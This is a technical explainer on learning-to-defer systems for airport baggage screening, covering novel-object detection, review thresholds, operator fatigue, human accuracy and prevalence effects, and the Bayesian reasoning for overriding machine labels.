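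According to Mao, researchers including Mozannar himself showed in 2023 that minimising the 2020 method's loss can fail to find a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule, even when the chosen type of model contains one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reports that extensions to several experts have the same weakness.

Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, argue against choosing between the person's decision and the machine's. In their example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four classes an object belongs to. The machine knows one fact and the expert knows the other. Each alone is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them does better, but anyone who has both facts is always right. They propose asking the expert for the missing information and giving it to a second model, which makes the decision. At a checkpoint,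 the officer can combine the information, because the scan stays on the screen while the officer looks inside the bag.

### Why a learned rule can miss novel objects

All the training examples for these rules show objects from known classes. The "defer" score therefore reflects where officers do better than the classifier on known objects, such as laptops and hair dryers. If the classifier correctly labels 97% of things that look like hair dryers and officers correctly label 90%, the rule learns to leave such images to the classifier. It will also leave the classifier to label an unfamiliar gadget that looks like a hair dryer, even though none of the available labels is correct.

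The probability that a label is right depends on whether the object is familiar at all. If q is the probability that an object with this appearance is novel, then

p(label is right) = (1 − q) × max p(class i)

If an object has a 95% softmax value and a 90% chance (q) of belonging to no class the classifier knows, its label has a 9.5% chance of being right. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would accept the label at 95% but reject it at 9.5%. However, nobody can estimate q from familiar training images alone.

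*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best rule for a system that faces both uncertain labels and novel inputs. The rule uses the highest class probability and a density ratio, which measures how much more often an image like this one occurs among familiar objects than among novel ones. If missing a novel object carries no penalty, the rule reduces to Chow's rule, which uses only the highest class probability. A developer who selects bags for review by softmax confidence alone is therefore, in effect, treating missed novel objects as harmless.

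A system that uses a novelty score instead of confidence can miss familiar objects it has mislabelled. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that methods for detecting novel inputs often make it harder to tell correct labels from wrong ones among familiar images. For example, a good novelty score should not flag a hair dryer that might be a power bank, because the object is familiar. The system therefore needs both confidence and novelty scores.

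Some experimental evidence suggests that learned deferral is unreliable on unusual images. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) tested it on images degraded by blur and noise. Lowering the penalty for deferral should send more images to the expert, but with one method it sometimes sent fewer. Another method, which trains the classifier and the deferral rule in two stages, performed poorly, especially on noisy images. The study concluded that such failures limit the practical use of learned deferral. But the images showed known classes, so these results are only indirect evidence about novel objects.

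The system's estimate of the operator's accuracy can be wrong too. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) warns that if an expert's behaviour changes after training, the system will give the expert cases that the machine would handle better, and vice versa. Novel objects could have the same effect even if the operator hasn't changed, because an operator's record on laptops may be a poor guide to how well they identify new gadgets.

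### How many flags a checkpoint can handle

Suppose an airport scans 100,000 bags a day and 100 of them hold a novel object. A detector flags 95% of those 100 bags and 5% of the others. With a higher threshold, it flags 0.5% of the others but catches only 60% of the novel objects. Each review takes 30 seconds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Novel objects flagged | 95 | 60 |
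| Familiar bags flagged | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Total flags | 5,090 | about 560 |
| Share of flags that are novel | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| Review time per day | 42 hours | under 5 hours |
| Novel objects missed | 5 | 40 |

At the lower threshold, 98 of every 100 flags are false, even though the detector is far better than most in the benchmarks. As with alarms, this is because the base rate is low.

The lower threshold finds 35 more novel objects than the higher one but takes nearly 38 more hours of officer time, or about 65 minutes for each additional object. By the cost rule, the lower threshold is worth using only if finding a novel object is worth that much time. If one novel object in a hundred were dangerous, finding each additional dangerous object would take about 108 hours.

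Real detectors may perform much worse. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) notes that detectors on a widely used benchmark let through 60% to 96% of novel inputs when developers set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar ones. At the checkpoint, such a detector would still raise about 5,000 false flags a day but catch only 4 to 40 of the 100 novel objects.

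An airport often has a fixed number of officers and no agreed measure of the harm a missed object would cause. Pugnana and colleagues proved that when an expert can review at most a given share of inputs, the best rule is to rank the inputs by how much a review would reduce the expected loss, then send those at the top until the limit is reached. Twenty hours of officer time would cover the top 2,400 bags.

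*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) applies the same idea to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a bag holds a prohibited item. If the classifier gives a probability p, a perfect reviewer prevents an expected min(p, 1 − p) mistakes, which is 0.5 when p is 50% and 0.02 when p is 98%. To get the most correct decisions, the system should review the bags closest to 50% first, and each further hour of review prevents fewer mistakes than the last. This calculation assumes that reviewers never err and that the classifier's probabilities are accurate. The second assumption fails for novel objects. If a novel gadget gets a 95% score for "handgun", reviewing it appears to prevent only 0.05 expected mistakes, so it would be near the back of the queue. An airport that ranks bags this way would have to set aside some review time for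 bags with high novelty scores.

### Moving the threshold with human answers

A threshold that looks good before release may miss many of the novel objects that turn up in use. Vishwakarma and colleagues adjust the threshold during use, based on what people find when they examine the inputs. Their method works with any novelty score and limits the share of novel objects that pass as familiar. The limit was 5% in their experiments. They call this share the false-positive rate, but it measures the opposite error from a false flag, which is a familiar object marked as novel.

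The procedure runs as follows:

1. At first the system flags everything, and a person decides whether each object is novel or familiar.
2. For each possible threshold, the system estimates what share of the novel objects found so far would have passed unflagged.
3. It adds a safety margin to that estimate, because a small sample can be misleading.
4. It adopts the highest threshold for which estimate plus margin is at most 5%. If there is none, it keeps flagging everything.
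5. From then on it flags inputs above the threshold, but also sends a random 20% of the others to a person. A novel object found in these spot checks counts five times, to stand for the four that the checks would have missed.
6. After every new input it repeats the calculation.

The margin explains why the first phase is long. While people are still examining everything, the version used in the experiments is

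margin = 0.5 × √((log log(0.75N) + log 5) / N)

where N is the number of novel objects found. The margin is 8.8 percentage points after 100 novel objects and 4.8 after 354. Before that it exceeds 5% for most of the way by itself, so no threshold qualifies even if the score separates the two groups perfectly. In the simulations, the first usable threshold came after an average of 1,770 inputs when 20% were novel, and after 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both figures work out at about 354 novel objects.

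At the checkpoint only one bag in a thousand holds a novel object, so officers would have to examine about 354,000 bags first. Checking every bag, this would take three and a half days at more than 800 hours of work a day. Spot checks also take many hours. If the system leaves about 95,000 bags a day unflagged, checking 20% of them takes about 160 hours, nearly four times as long as checking the 5,090 flags in the table. Checking 1% would take 8 hours, but each missed object found would then count a hundred times, which makes the estimate less certain. If 5% of novel objects pass unflagged, reaching the same margin of error would take roughly five times as many novel objects.

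Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that their method keeps the miss rate within the limit with high probability once people have found enough novel objects. The proof assumes that inputs arrive independently, that neither familiar nor novel objects change over time, that extreme scores are rare, and that the person's answers are correct. The last assumption matters at a checkpoint, because officers are presumably most likely to mistake a gadget for something familiar when it closely resembles a known class. The estimate would then omit those gadgets, so the miss rate would look too low and the threshold could rise too far.

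The method was tested on 100,000 simulated scores and on photographs, with CIFAR-10 as the known classes. A fixed threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs missed far more than 5% of novel ones. Only the versions of the method with a safety margin stayed within the limit. The margin used in the proof can be too cautious in practice, so the experiments used a smaller one, with constants taken from a simulation of biased coins.

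In one test, the limit failed for a time after the researchers switched the novel objects halfway through from digits and textures to more varied photographs. Estimates based on all past answers adjusted slowly, so the researchers tried using only the most recent 5,000 or 10,000 novel objects. The smaller window detected the change sooner but left the threshold further from its best value. A checkpoint that receives 100 novel objects a day would take 50 days to fill even the smaller window, and new products could arrive before then.

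The method does not limit the operators' workload. If the novelty score is poor, the system can keep misses below 5% only by flagging most of the bags. A fixed review budget caps the hours but lets the number of missed objects grow.

### Operators whose accuracy changes

Most deferral rules assume that the operator is as accurate at the end of a shift as at the start. Two papers from 2026 drop that assumption, but neither measured fatigue in people using a deferral system.

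Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, simulated it with a formula. The operator's accuracy first rises during a short warm-up and then falls:

accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp(k(w − m)))

Here w is the number of images the operator has handled, m is the number at which half the decline has happened, and k controls how steep the decline is. In one of the paper's examples, applied to a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% by the tenth image the operator handles, then falls to 85% after 75 and just over 70% after 120.

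Under this model, each deferral makes the operator less accurate on later images. The researchers therefore trained the system by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the results of whole sessions and can save the operator for harder cases. They compared it with four existing methods on everyday photographs, emotional photographs, and microscope images of colon tissue and mouse bone. For the same share of images left to the machine, their system was the most accurate on every dataset. But the simulated operator doesn't recover during a session and makes mistakes at random, regardless of how difficult an image is. The results therefore show that the system can exploit this pattern of fatigue, but not whether real operators follow it.

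Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, stayed closer to real behaviour. They keep the rule of Mozannar and Sontag but let the operator's chance of being right vary with time, so the system defers when

max p(class i) ≤ p(operator is right at time t)

The system estimates the right-hand side from the usual course of a session and from whether the operator's recent answers were correct. The main test used simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three people who had labelled CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy was higher than under a rule that ignored time, rising from 90.4% to 93.7% for one annotator, 91.5% to 93.7% for another, and 93.9% to 94.8% for the third.

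Replaying 200 answers that each annotator had actually given produced similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. This is the best evidence so far that the approach suits real people, but because the answers were already recorded, the system's choices could not affect how tired the annotators were. A test on chest X-rays used a simulated radiologist based on a published fatigue study, and exaggerated the changes in accuracy to make the methods easier to compare.

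Human accuracy can change considerably in practice. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases correctly cleared) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A similar drop among airport operators would mean more false alarms as the morning went on.

Neither paper tested objects from outside the known classes, and the rule can be wrong for those. When the operator tires, the system leaves more images to the classifier. This made sense in one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, where the classifier was right 65% of the time and a tired operator only 40% to 50%. But the classifier is never right on a novel object, while even a tired operator may recognise it or at least declare it unknown. A system should therefore keep flagging objects with high novelty scores however tired the operator is. Mou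 and colleagues also point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the operator has recovered, so they suggest deferring occasionally to check.

If several officers are on duty, the system can send the bag to a rested one. Mou and colleagues propose this as an extension, in which the system keeps a separate running estimate of each officer's accuracy. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which both the available experts and their reliability change from one round to the next.

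## How accurately people judge the objects sent to them

The classifier's label for a novel object is always wrong, so an officer's label can hardly be less accurate. Most flagged objects are familiar, though, and for these an officer can replace a correct label with a wrong one. Nobody seems to have measured how accurately people perform the whole task, but researchers have tested parts of it, using distorted photographs, threats that novices had never seen, and rare targets among many harmless images.

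### People and machines on distorted images

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that people no longer generally cope far better than classifiers with images unlike the training data, as they once did. They took photographs in 16 categories, such as birds, boats and tools, and distorted them in six ways that are very rare on the web. One distortion rebuilt the photograph from small tiles of other pictures, another broke it into bent vertical lines, and a third covered it with stickers. Nineteen students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a category, over 11,400 trials in total. The researchers ran 58 vision models on the same task, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of it.

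The best model did far better than the best person on images with stickers, geometric shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. They were about equal on the other three distortions, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical-line distortion. That advantage may be temporary, because training one model on the distortions raised its accuracy on vertical-line images from 51% to 94%.

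People also keep some advantage on blurred images. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared several types of model with existing human data on 65 combinations of distortion and strength. They ranked these by their effect on people:

difficulty = (average score on distorted images − average score on clear images) / standard deviation on clear images

The score is log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), so a lower score means a harder condition. Models were usually more accurate than people on clear images but often less accurate on heavily blurred ones. In 11 of the 65 conditions, people did no better than guessing.

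These results concern known classes in degraded images, so they are weak evidence about novel objects. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so people may have lost some of the advantages they had in these tests.

### Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

An operator can be less accurate than the machine overall and still correct many of its errors, provided the two fail on different images. Researchers measure this with error consistency:

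κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a κ of 0 means they share no more errors than expected by chance. Li, Klein and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for people and models. Xu and colleagues found that people's errors resembled other people's more than any model's did.

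Suppose an officer and a classifier are each right 80% of the time. If κ is 0, the officer correctly labels 80% of the objects that the classifier gets wrong, but if κ is 0.4, the officer correctly labels only 48% of them. An officer's accuracy on ordinary bags can therefore be much higher than the share of the classifier's errors that the officer will catch.

### Objects that are new to the operator

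Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021), in *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, tested whether novices could find threats they had never seen. They trained three groups of 20 people to sort X-ray images of single objects into categories. One group practised on threats, another on harmless items, and the third on both. Everyone then saw 168 bags for five seconds each and judged whether each bag contained a threat. Half of the bags did, and none of those threats had appeared in training.

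The researchers separated the ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones, called sensitivity, from the general tendency to call bags safe, called the criterion:

sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The hit rate is the share of dangerous bags that a person calls dangerous. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A person with a higher criterion needs more evidence before calling a bag dangerous.

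| Training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 |
| Harmless items only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 |

People who had learned the harmless items were better at telling bags with threats from bags without them, even if they had never practised on threats. This is encouraging for airports, where officers see harmless items all day. But even the group trained on both harmless items and threats missed 30% of the threats. In a later experiment, the share of threats people detected fell from 67% to about 41% when the objects in a bag overlapped more. The harmless items in these tests came from categories that the researchers had used in training, so a harmless gadget of a new kind would probably cause more false alarms, especially among people who treat whatever they don't recognise as dangerous.

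Operators can't rely on their own surprise to judge whether an object is new to the classifier. Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Perspective* that an image can look odd to a person even when the training data covers everything it shows. Their tool displays similar images and typical examples of the class beside the image in question, which helped online workers judge faster and more accurately whether an image was atypical. The same display might help an officer, although the workers did not have to identify unknown objects at a checkpoint.

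### The prevalence effect

People miss a target more often when it is rare, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2007 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched realistic X-ray images of bags for threats. They missed 20% of the threats when half the bags contained one, and 46% when 2% did.

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, also found the prevalence effect in newly trained airport officers. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers examined five sets of bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers detected a larger share of these weapons in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

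In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of trials from a smartphone game about baggage screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. This matters for novel threats because each kind is much rarer than threats in general.

The best recent check is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one (their criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from harmless items, did not change reliably. False alarms usually fall when targets are rare. The low-prevalence effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and the analysis found no reliable difference between novices and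 professionals.

People tend to miss targets more often when they are rare, though the size of this effect is less certain than its existence. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

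Remedies for missed rare targets have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe's group tried. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms.

### When a system sends mostly one class

Deferral rules change the mix of objects that an operator sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested how three rules change this mix and whether that affects people's accuracy. The first rule defers when the classifier's confidence is low, as Chow's rule does. The second compares the classifier's confidence with a model of human error, and the third is trained together with the classifier.

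All three systems deferred rare classes disproportionately, probably because a classifier is less confident about classes with few training examples. In a set of chest X-rays, collapsed lungs made up 3.2% of the training images. When the systems deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. But if collapsed lungs were equally rare among the test images, they would make up only 12% to 16% of the deferred cases.

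A queue can become much more lopsided when a class is rare in training but common in use. To create this situation, the researchers cut the number of training examples of one class and again deferred 10% of cases. The table gives that class's share of the deferred cases before and after the cut.

| Data | Joint training | Low confidence | Comparison with human error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies, 2 classes | 51% → 90% | 53% → 91% | 46% → 67% |
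| Tweets, 3 classes | 47% → 93% | 47% → 92% | 50% → 90% |
| Everyday photographs, 10 classes | 6% → 30% | 7% → 27% | 7% → 33% |

They then recruited 300 people online to sort galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth", and kept 226 after excluding those who repeatedly left the browser tab. Each participant saw six examples of each class, did four practice trials and classified 150 galaxies that the joint-training method had deferred. One group saw equal numbers of the two classes, a second saw 90% smooth galaxies, and a third saw 90% non-smooth ones. Nobody received feedback during the task.

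| Mix of galaxies | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% smooth, 50% non-smooth | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures follow from the overall averages. People in both lopsided groups did worse on the common class than the balanced group did, but they did not become worse at the task in general. If the two classes count equally, average accuracy is about 75%, 74% and 72%, and the groups did not differ overall in the statistical test. Accuracy over all images fell by about ten points because most of the images belonged to the common class.

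The researchers had removed galaxies with atypical features and those on which earlier annotators often disagreed, so the images did not show novel objects. The participants were not astronomers either. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the mix, but it does not measure how well experts judge strange objects.

### Why the common class suffered

The prevalence effect predicts more mistakes on the rare class, but Pesenti and colleagues found the opposite. They suggest that participants expected a more even mix and adjusted their answers to fit. Psychologists call this the test-taker's effect, after students who doubt a correct answer because they have already chosen the same letter several times in a row. The accuracies in the table fit this explanation, since they imply that the group shown 90% smooth galaxies answered "non-smooth" about 43% of the time, although only 10% were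 non-smooth.

As further evidence, the researchers looked at participants' switches from one answer to the other. In the lopsided groups, but not in the balanced group, a switch was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and not conclusive.

This evidence that runs influence people is weaker than it looks, because the same pattern can arise without any such influence. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, most long runs are of "smooth" answers. Ending one means answering "non-smooth", which is usually wrong because few of the galaxies are non-smooth. If people judged every image independently with the accuracies in the table, 64% of switches after a single answer would be right, but only 43% of those after a run of five.

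Caruso and colleagues describe another effect that would fit the main result, called prevalence-induced concept change. When people sort items one at a time without feedback and one category becomes rare, they start to include more borderline cases in it. A participant who hardly ever sees a non-smooth galaxy might begin to count faint irregularities as structure. But a gradually widening category should make accuracy decline gradually, and accuracy stayed steady across the session. The widening could still have happened within the first few dozen images.

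Telling some participants the true mix in advance would help separate the explanations. If the effect occurred only because they expected a more even mix, that information should remove most of it. Pesenti and colleagues proposed telling people the mix as a possible remedy but did not test it.

Airport officers would overlook the few dangerous objects among the flagged ones if the prevalence effect dominated, but would treat too many harmless objects as dangerous if the effect in the galaxy experiment did. Identifying a single flagged object is more like sorting galaxies than searching a whole bag. Feedback probably matters as well. An officer who opens each flagged bag soon learns that nearly all are harmless and may start to miss threats, while a remote reviewer who never learns what was inside is more likely to raise false alarms.

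### Differences between reviewers

Average accuracy also doesn't show how much people differ. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of face recognition and compared their judgements of how similar faces looked with those of six facial-recognition systems, in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*. The systems agreed most with the people who scored highest on the test, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Agreement sometimes also depended on whether the faces were Black or white, and this difference varied between systems. Dobolyi said of an average reviewer, "that person may not be better than a specific model".

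The study measured agreement about similarity, not how often reviewers corrected a false match. High scorers may be best suited to making these corrections because they are more accurate. But if their judgments of facial similarity are close to the software's ratings, they may also make more of the same mistakes. Testing reviewers on false matches the software has produced would show whether their greater accuracy outweighs this problem.

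People also differ in how well they tell AI-generated faces from real ones. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues tested 36 super-recognisers, people with exceptional ability to recognise faces, on this task. The super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15% and a group of motivated volunteers by 7%, so motivation may account for part of the gap between a typical person and a super-recogniser. Skill with faces may not carry over to X-rays of unfamiliar gadgets.

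### What an organisation has to measure

To claim that its operators judge flagged objects accurately, an organisation needs results from flagged objects, with novel and familiar ones counted separately. At the lower threshold in the checkpoint example, 98% of flagged bags hold only familiar objects, so an officer who called every object familiar would be right about 98% of flagged bags but would never identify a novel object. The organisation should also record how often officers stop dangerous novel objects, whether or not the officers can name them.

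It also has to compare each decision with the machine's label for the same object:

gain = p(machine wrong) × p(operator right, given machine wrong) − p(machine right) × p(operator wrong, given machine right)

If a classifier labels 1,000 familiar objects and is right 80% of the time, it makes 200 errors. An officer who corrects 48% of those errors fixes 96 labels. If the officer also wrongly changes 12% of the 800 correct labels, that adds 96 errors, and accuracy stays at 80%. The officer in the earlier example, with 80% accuracy and a κ of 0.4, would correct and spoil labels at exactly these rates if the officer's answer always replaced the classifier's.

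An airport needs these figures for each officer. To estimate a detection rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, it must test each officer on about 246 dangerous objects. In the checkpoint example, if one novel object in a hundred is dangerous, the system flags about one dangerous novel object a day. With 100 officers sharing the flags, each would need about 70 years to see that many.

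An airport therefore has to insert test objects among the real ones. They should be new to the officer, because recognising a repeated object is partly a test of memory. They should also be rare, because the screeners in the 2013 experiment detected more threats when threats were common. Telling officers the result of every test, but not of their real decisions, may change the behaviour the airport is trying to measure. If officers normally see the machine's label on the screen, the tests should include it, because it can influence their answer.

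## When the operator should override the machine's label

An operator should override a label when acting on it has a higher expected loss than another available action. The deferral rule compares expected losses before anyone has looked at the object. By the time the operator decides, the effort of review has already been spent, and the operator has seen evidence that could only be predicted when the rule was applied.

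A wrong label for a novel object can still lead to the right action, as when the classifier labels a harmless gadget a hair dryer and the gadget is let through. The officer therefore has to judge whether the resulting verdict, "harmless" or "threat", is correct.

### Combining the base rate, the label and the operator's evidence

The probability of a threat depends on how common threats are, on the machine's verdict and on what the operator has noticed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them as odds:

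odds of a threat = base-rate odds × machine's likelihood ratio × operator's likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how often a piece of evidence occurs with threats divided by how often it occurs with harmless objects. If officers notice suspicious wiring in 80% of threats and 10% of harmless objects, the likelihood ratio is 8.

The figures in this example are invented. One in a hundred objects is a threat, among familiar and novel objects alike. The machine labels an object "harmless", but the officer has noticed the wiring. Opening the bag always reveals a threat if there is one, and missing a threat is 100 times as bad as opening a bag. The officer should therefore open the bag if the probability of a threat is above 1%.

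| | Familiar object | Novel object |
|---|---|---|
| Share of threats with the verdict "harmless" | 5% | 50% |
| Share of harmless objects with the verdict "harmless" | 95% | 70% |
| Machine's likelihood ratio | 0.053 | 0.714 |
| Odds of a threat | 1/99 × 0.053 × 8 = 0.0043 | 1/99 × 0.714 × 8 = 0.058 |
| Probability of a threat | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| Expected cost of passing the bag | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| Cost of opening the bag | 1 | 1 |
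| Decision | Accept | Override |

The officer has the same evidence in both columns, but it is too weak to override the machine's verdict on a familiar object. To justify opening the bag, the evidence must be stronger than 19 to 1 for a familiar object, but only stronger than 1.4 to 1 for a novel one. Novelty alone doesn't justify an override. Before the officer looks at it, a novel object with the verdict "harmless" has only a 0.7% chance of being a threat. Finding no suspicious wiring lowers that to about 0.2%, so the officer should let the bag pass.

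The same calculation applies when the machine raises an alarm and the officer wants to dismiss it. At the error rates in the table, 95% of familiar threats and 5% of familiar harmless objects set off an alarm, so the officer needs evidence of harmlessness stronger than 19 to 1. For novel objects, those rates are 50% and 30%, so evidence stronger than about 1.7 to 1 is enough.

These results depend on the base rate. The override in the right-hand column is correct only if more than about 0.18% of such objects are threats. Real threats are probably much rarer than that, but a missed bomb does far more harm than a hundred bag searches, which lowers the probability at which opening the bag is worthwhile.

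The officer also has to allow for false flags. If q is the probability that a flagged object really is novel, the machine's likelihood ratio is a mixture of the two columns:

ratio = (q × 50% + (1 − q) × 5%) / (q × 70% + (1 − q) × 95%)

In the checkpoint example used for setting thresholds, 1.9% of flagged objects were novel at the lower threshold and 10.7% at the higher one. With those values of q, the probability of a threat is 0.5% and 0.85% respectively, so the officer should accept the verdict in both cases. Overriding is better only when q exceeds 14%. A flag from either detector is therefore not enough to justify an override, even combined with the suspicious wiring. The officer needs some further reason to think the object is new to the classifier.

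### Declaring the object unknown

Declaring the object unknown leads to the safe default, which is the least harmful action available while it remains unidentified. At a checkpoint, this means holding and opening the bag.

Suppose the officer could also treat the object as a confirmed threat, by clearing the lane and calling the police. This costs 30 if the object is harmless and nothing extra if it is a threat. If p is the probability of a threat, the expected costs are:

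- pass the bag: 100 × p
- declare the object unknown and open the bag: 1
- treat it as a confirmed threat: 30 × (1 − p)

For the novel object in the table, these come to 5.5, 1 and 28.4. Opening the bag is the best choice for any probability between 1% and 96.7%, so the officer rarely needs to know what the object is.

This result depends on the safe default carrying a low loss. If holding the bag carried a loss of 20, perhaps because it meant closing the checkpoint, it would be the best choice only at probabilities between 20% and 33%. If the loss were above about 23, holding the bag would never be best. The loss may be this high when a car stops on a motorway because it can't identify an object ahead, since stopping there can cause a crash.

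### When the same feature misleads both

Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. That assumption fails if somebody builds a bomb into the shell of a hair dryer and the shell causes both the operator and the machine to miss the bomb.

In the example, officers notice nothing wrong with 20% of novel threats, and the machine labels 50% of them "harmless". If these errors are independent, 10% of novel threats get past both. If the machine also mislabels every threat the officer misses, 20% do. Suppose a warning has raised the threat rate to 5%, the officer notices nothing wrong with an object, and the machine labels it "harmless". The chance that it is a threat is 0.8% if the errors are independent and 1.6% if they overlap in this way. If the limit is 1%, the officer should pass the bag in the first case and open it in the second.

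*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for the mistake of treating agreement between a person and an AI as independent confirmation when their evidence overlaps. Its model separates two problems caused by the overlap. The AI's information adds less to what the person already knows, and the person then counts the shared evidence twice.

A shared error can also make disagreement more informative. Suppose the officer is suspicious of the gadget's metal barrel, and the machine usually misclassifies harmless gadgets with such barrels too, labelling only 20% of them "harmless" instead of 70%. If it labels this gadget "harmless", a harmless barrel is a less likely explanation for the officer's suspicion. The probability of a threat is then 17% rather than 5.5%, provided the machine still passes half of the threats that officers find suspicious.

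### The argument for overriding on novel objects

People who want operators to have the last word on unfamiliar objects can argue as follows:

1. Nobody has shown that the machine is accurate on novel objects.
2. The operator has evidence that the machine lacks.
3. The operator uses that evidence well.
4. Therefore, on novel objects, the operator's judgement should replace the machine's.

The scanner example assumes that the machine is much less accurate on novel objects, that the officer has noticed the wiring, and that such wiring is eight times as common in threats. Any of these three premises could be false at a real checkpoint.

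### The machine's unproven accuracy

Tests on known classes do not establish how a classifier performs on anything else, but its label for an unfamiliar object can still be informative. A new gadget that the classifier labels a hair dryer might be harmless more often than one it labels a handgun, even though both labels are wrong.

The officer only has to judge whether the machine is likely to be accurate enough on objects of this kind, not exactly how accurate it is. In the example, the probability of a threat would be 7.5% if the verdict "harmless" carried no information about novel objects, and 0.4% if it were as reliable as on familiar ones. The decision changes when the machine is eight times as likely to call a harmless object "harmless" as it is to call a threat "harmless", because the verdict then exactly balances the officer's evidence.

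A more serious objection is that the operator's accuracy on novel objects is also unproven. Operators learned what suspicious wiring looks like from existing devices, and new harmless gadgets may contain a lot of similar wiring. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a method for using expert judgement where algorithms are uninformative, but lists as a limitation that the method assumes a distribution that doesn't change over time. When the objects being screened change, an expert's past record can be misleading, as a classifier's can.

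Nobody knows the base rate of threats among future gadgets either. Base rates still matter for unique objects, because an officer who has to decide about hundreds of unique gadgets will make fewer serious mistakes by taking into account how many of them are dangerous. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his own circumstances make it certain either that he will or that he won't. Similarly, a gadget either is a threat or isn't, but the base rate is still useful because the officer doesn't know which.

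### What the operator knows and the machine does not

The best-known case for overriding a prediction comes from Paul Meehl, a psychologist who compared clinicians' judgements with statistical formulas. In 1954 he imagined an equation that predicted a 90% chance of a professor going to the cinema that night. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the equation.

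This override is easy to justify because the broken leg is not among the equation's inputs, anyone can verify it, and it almost settles the question. An officer has comparable evidence if a passenger switches on the gadget and it turns out to be a massager, or if a swab finds explosive. A feeling that the gadget looks odd is much weaker evidence, and its likelihood ratio may be close to 1, because harmless new products often look odd too.

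In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test of whether experts have information that an algorithm lacks. They applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score used nine facts about each patient, such as pulse and blood pressure, but not whether the patient took blood thinners, which a doctor could ask about.

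The test works like this:

1. Find pairs of patients who are the same, or nearly the same, on all nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients.
3. Count the wrong decisions in the resulting data, and repeat the procedure many times.
4. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all the swapped versions, the doctors knew something that the nine facts did not show.

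Swapping the decisions for two patients changes the number of errors only if the doctors treated them differently and their outcomes also differed. This was true of 44 out of 1,000 identical pairs. Swapping would have added errors in 42 of them and removed errors in only 2, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

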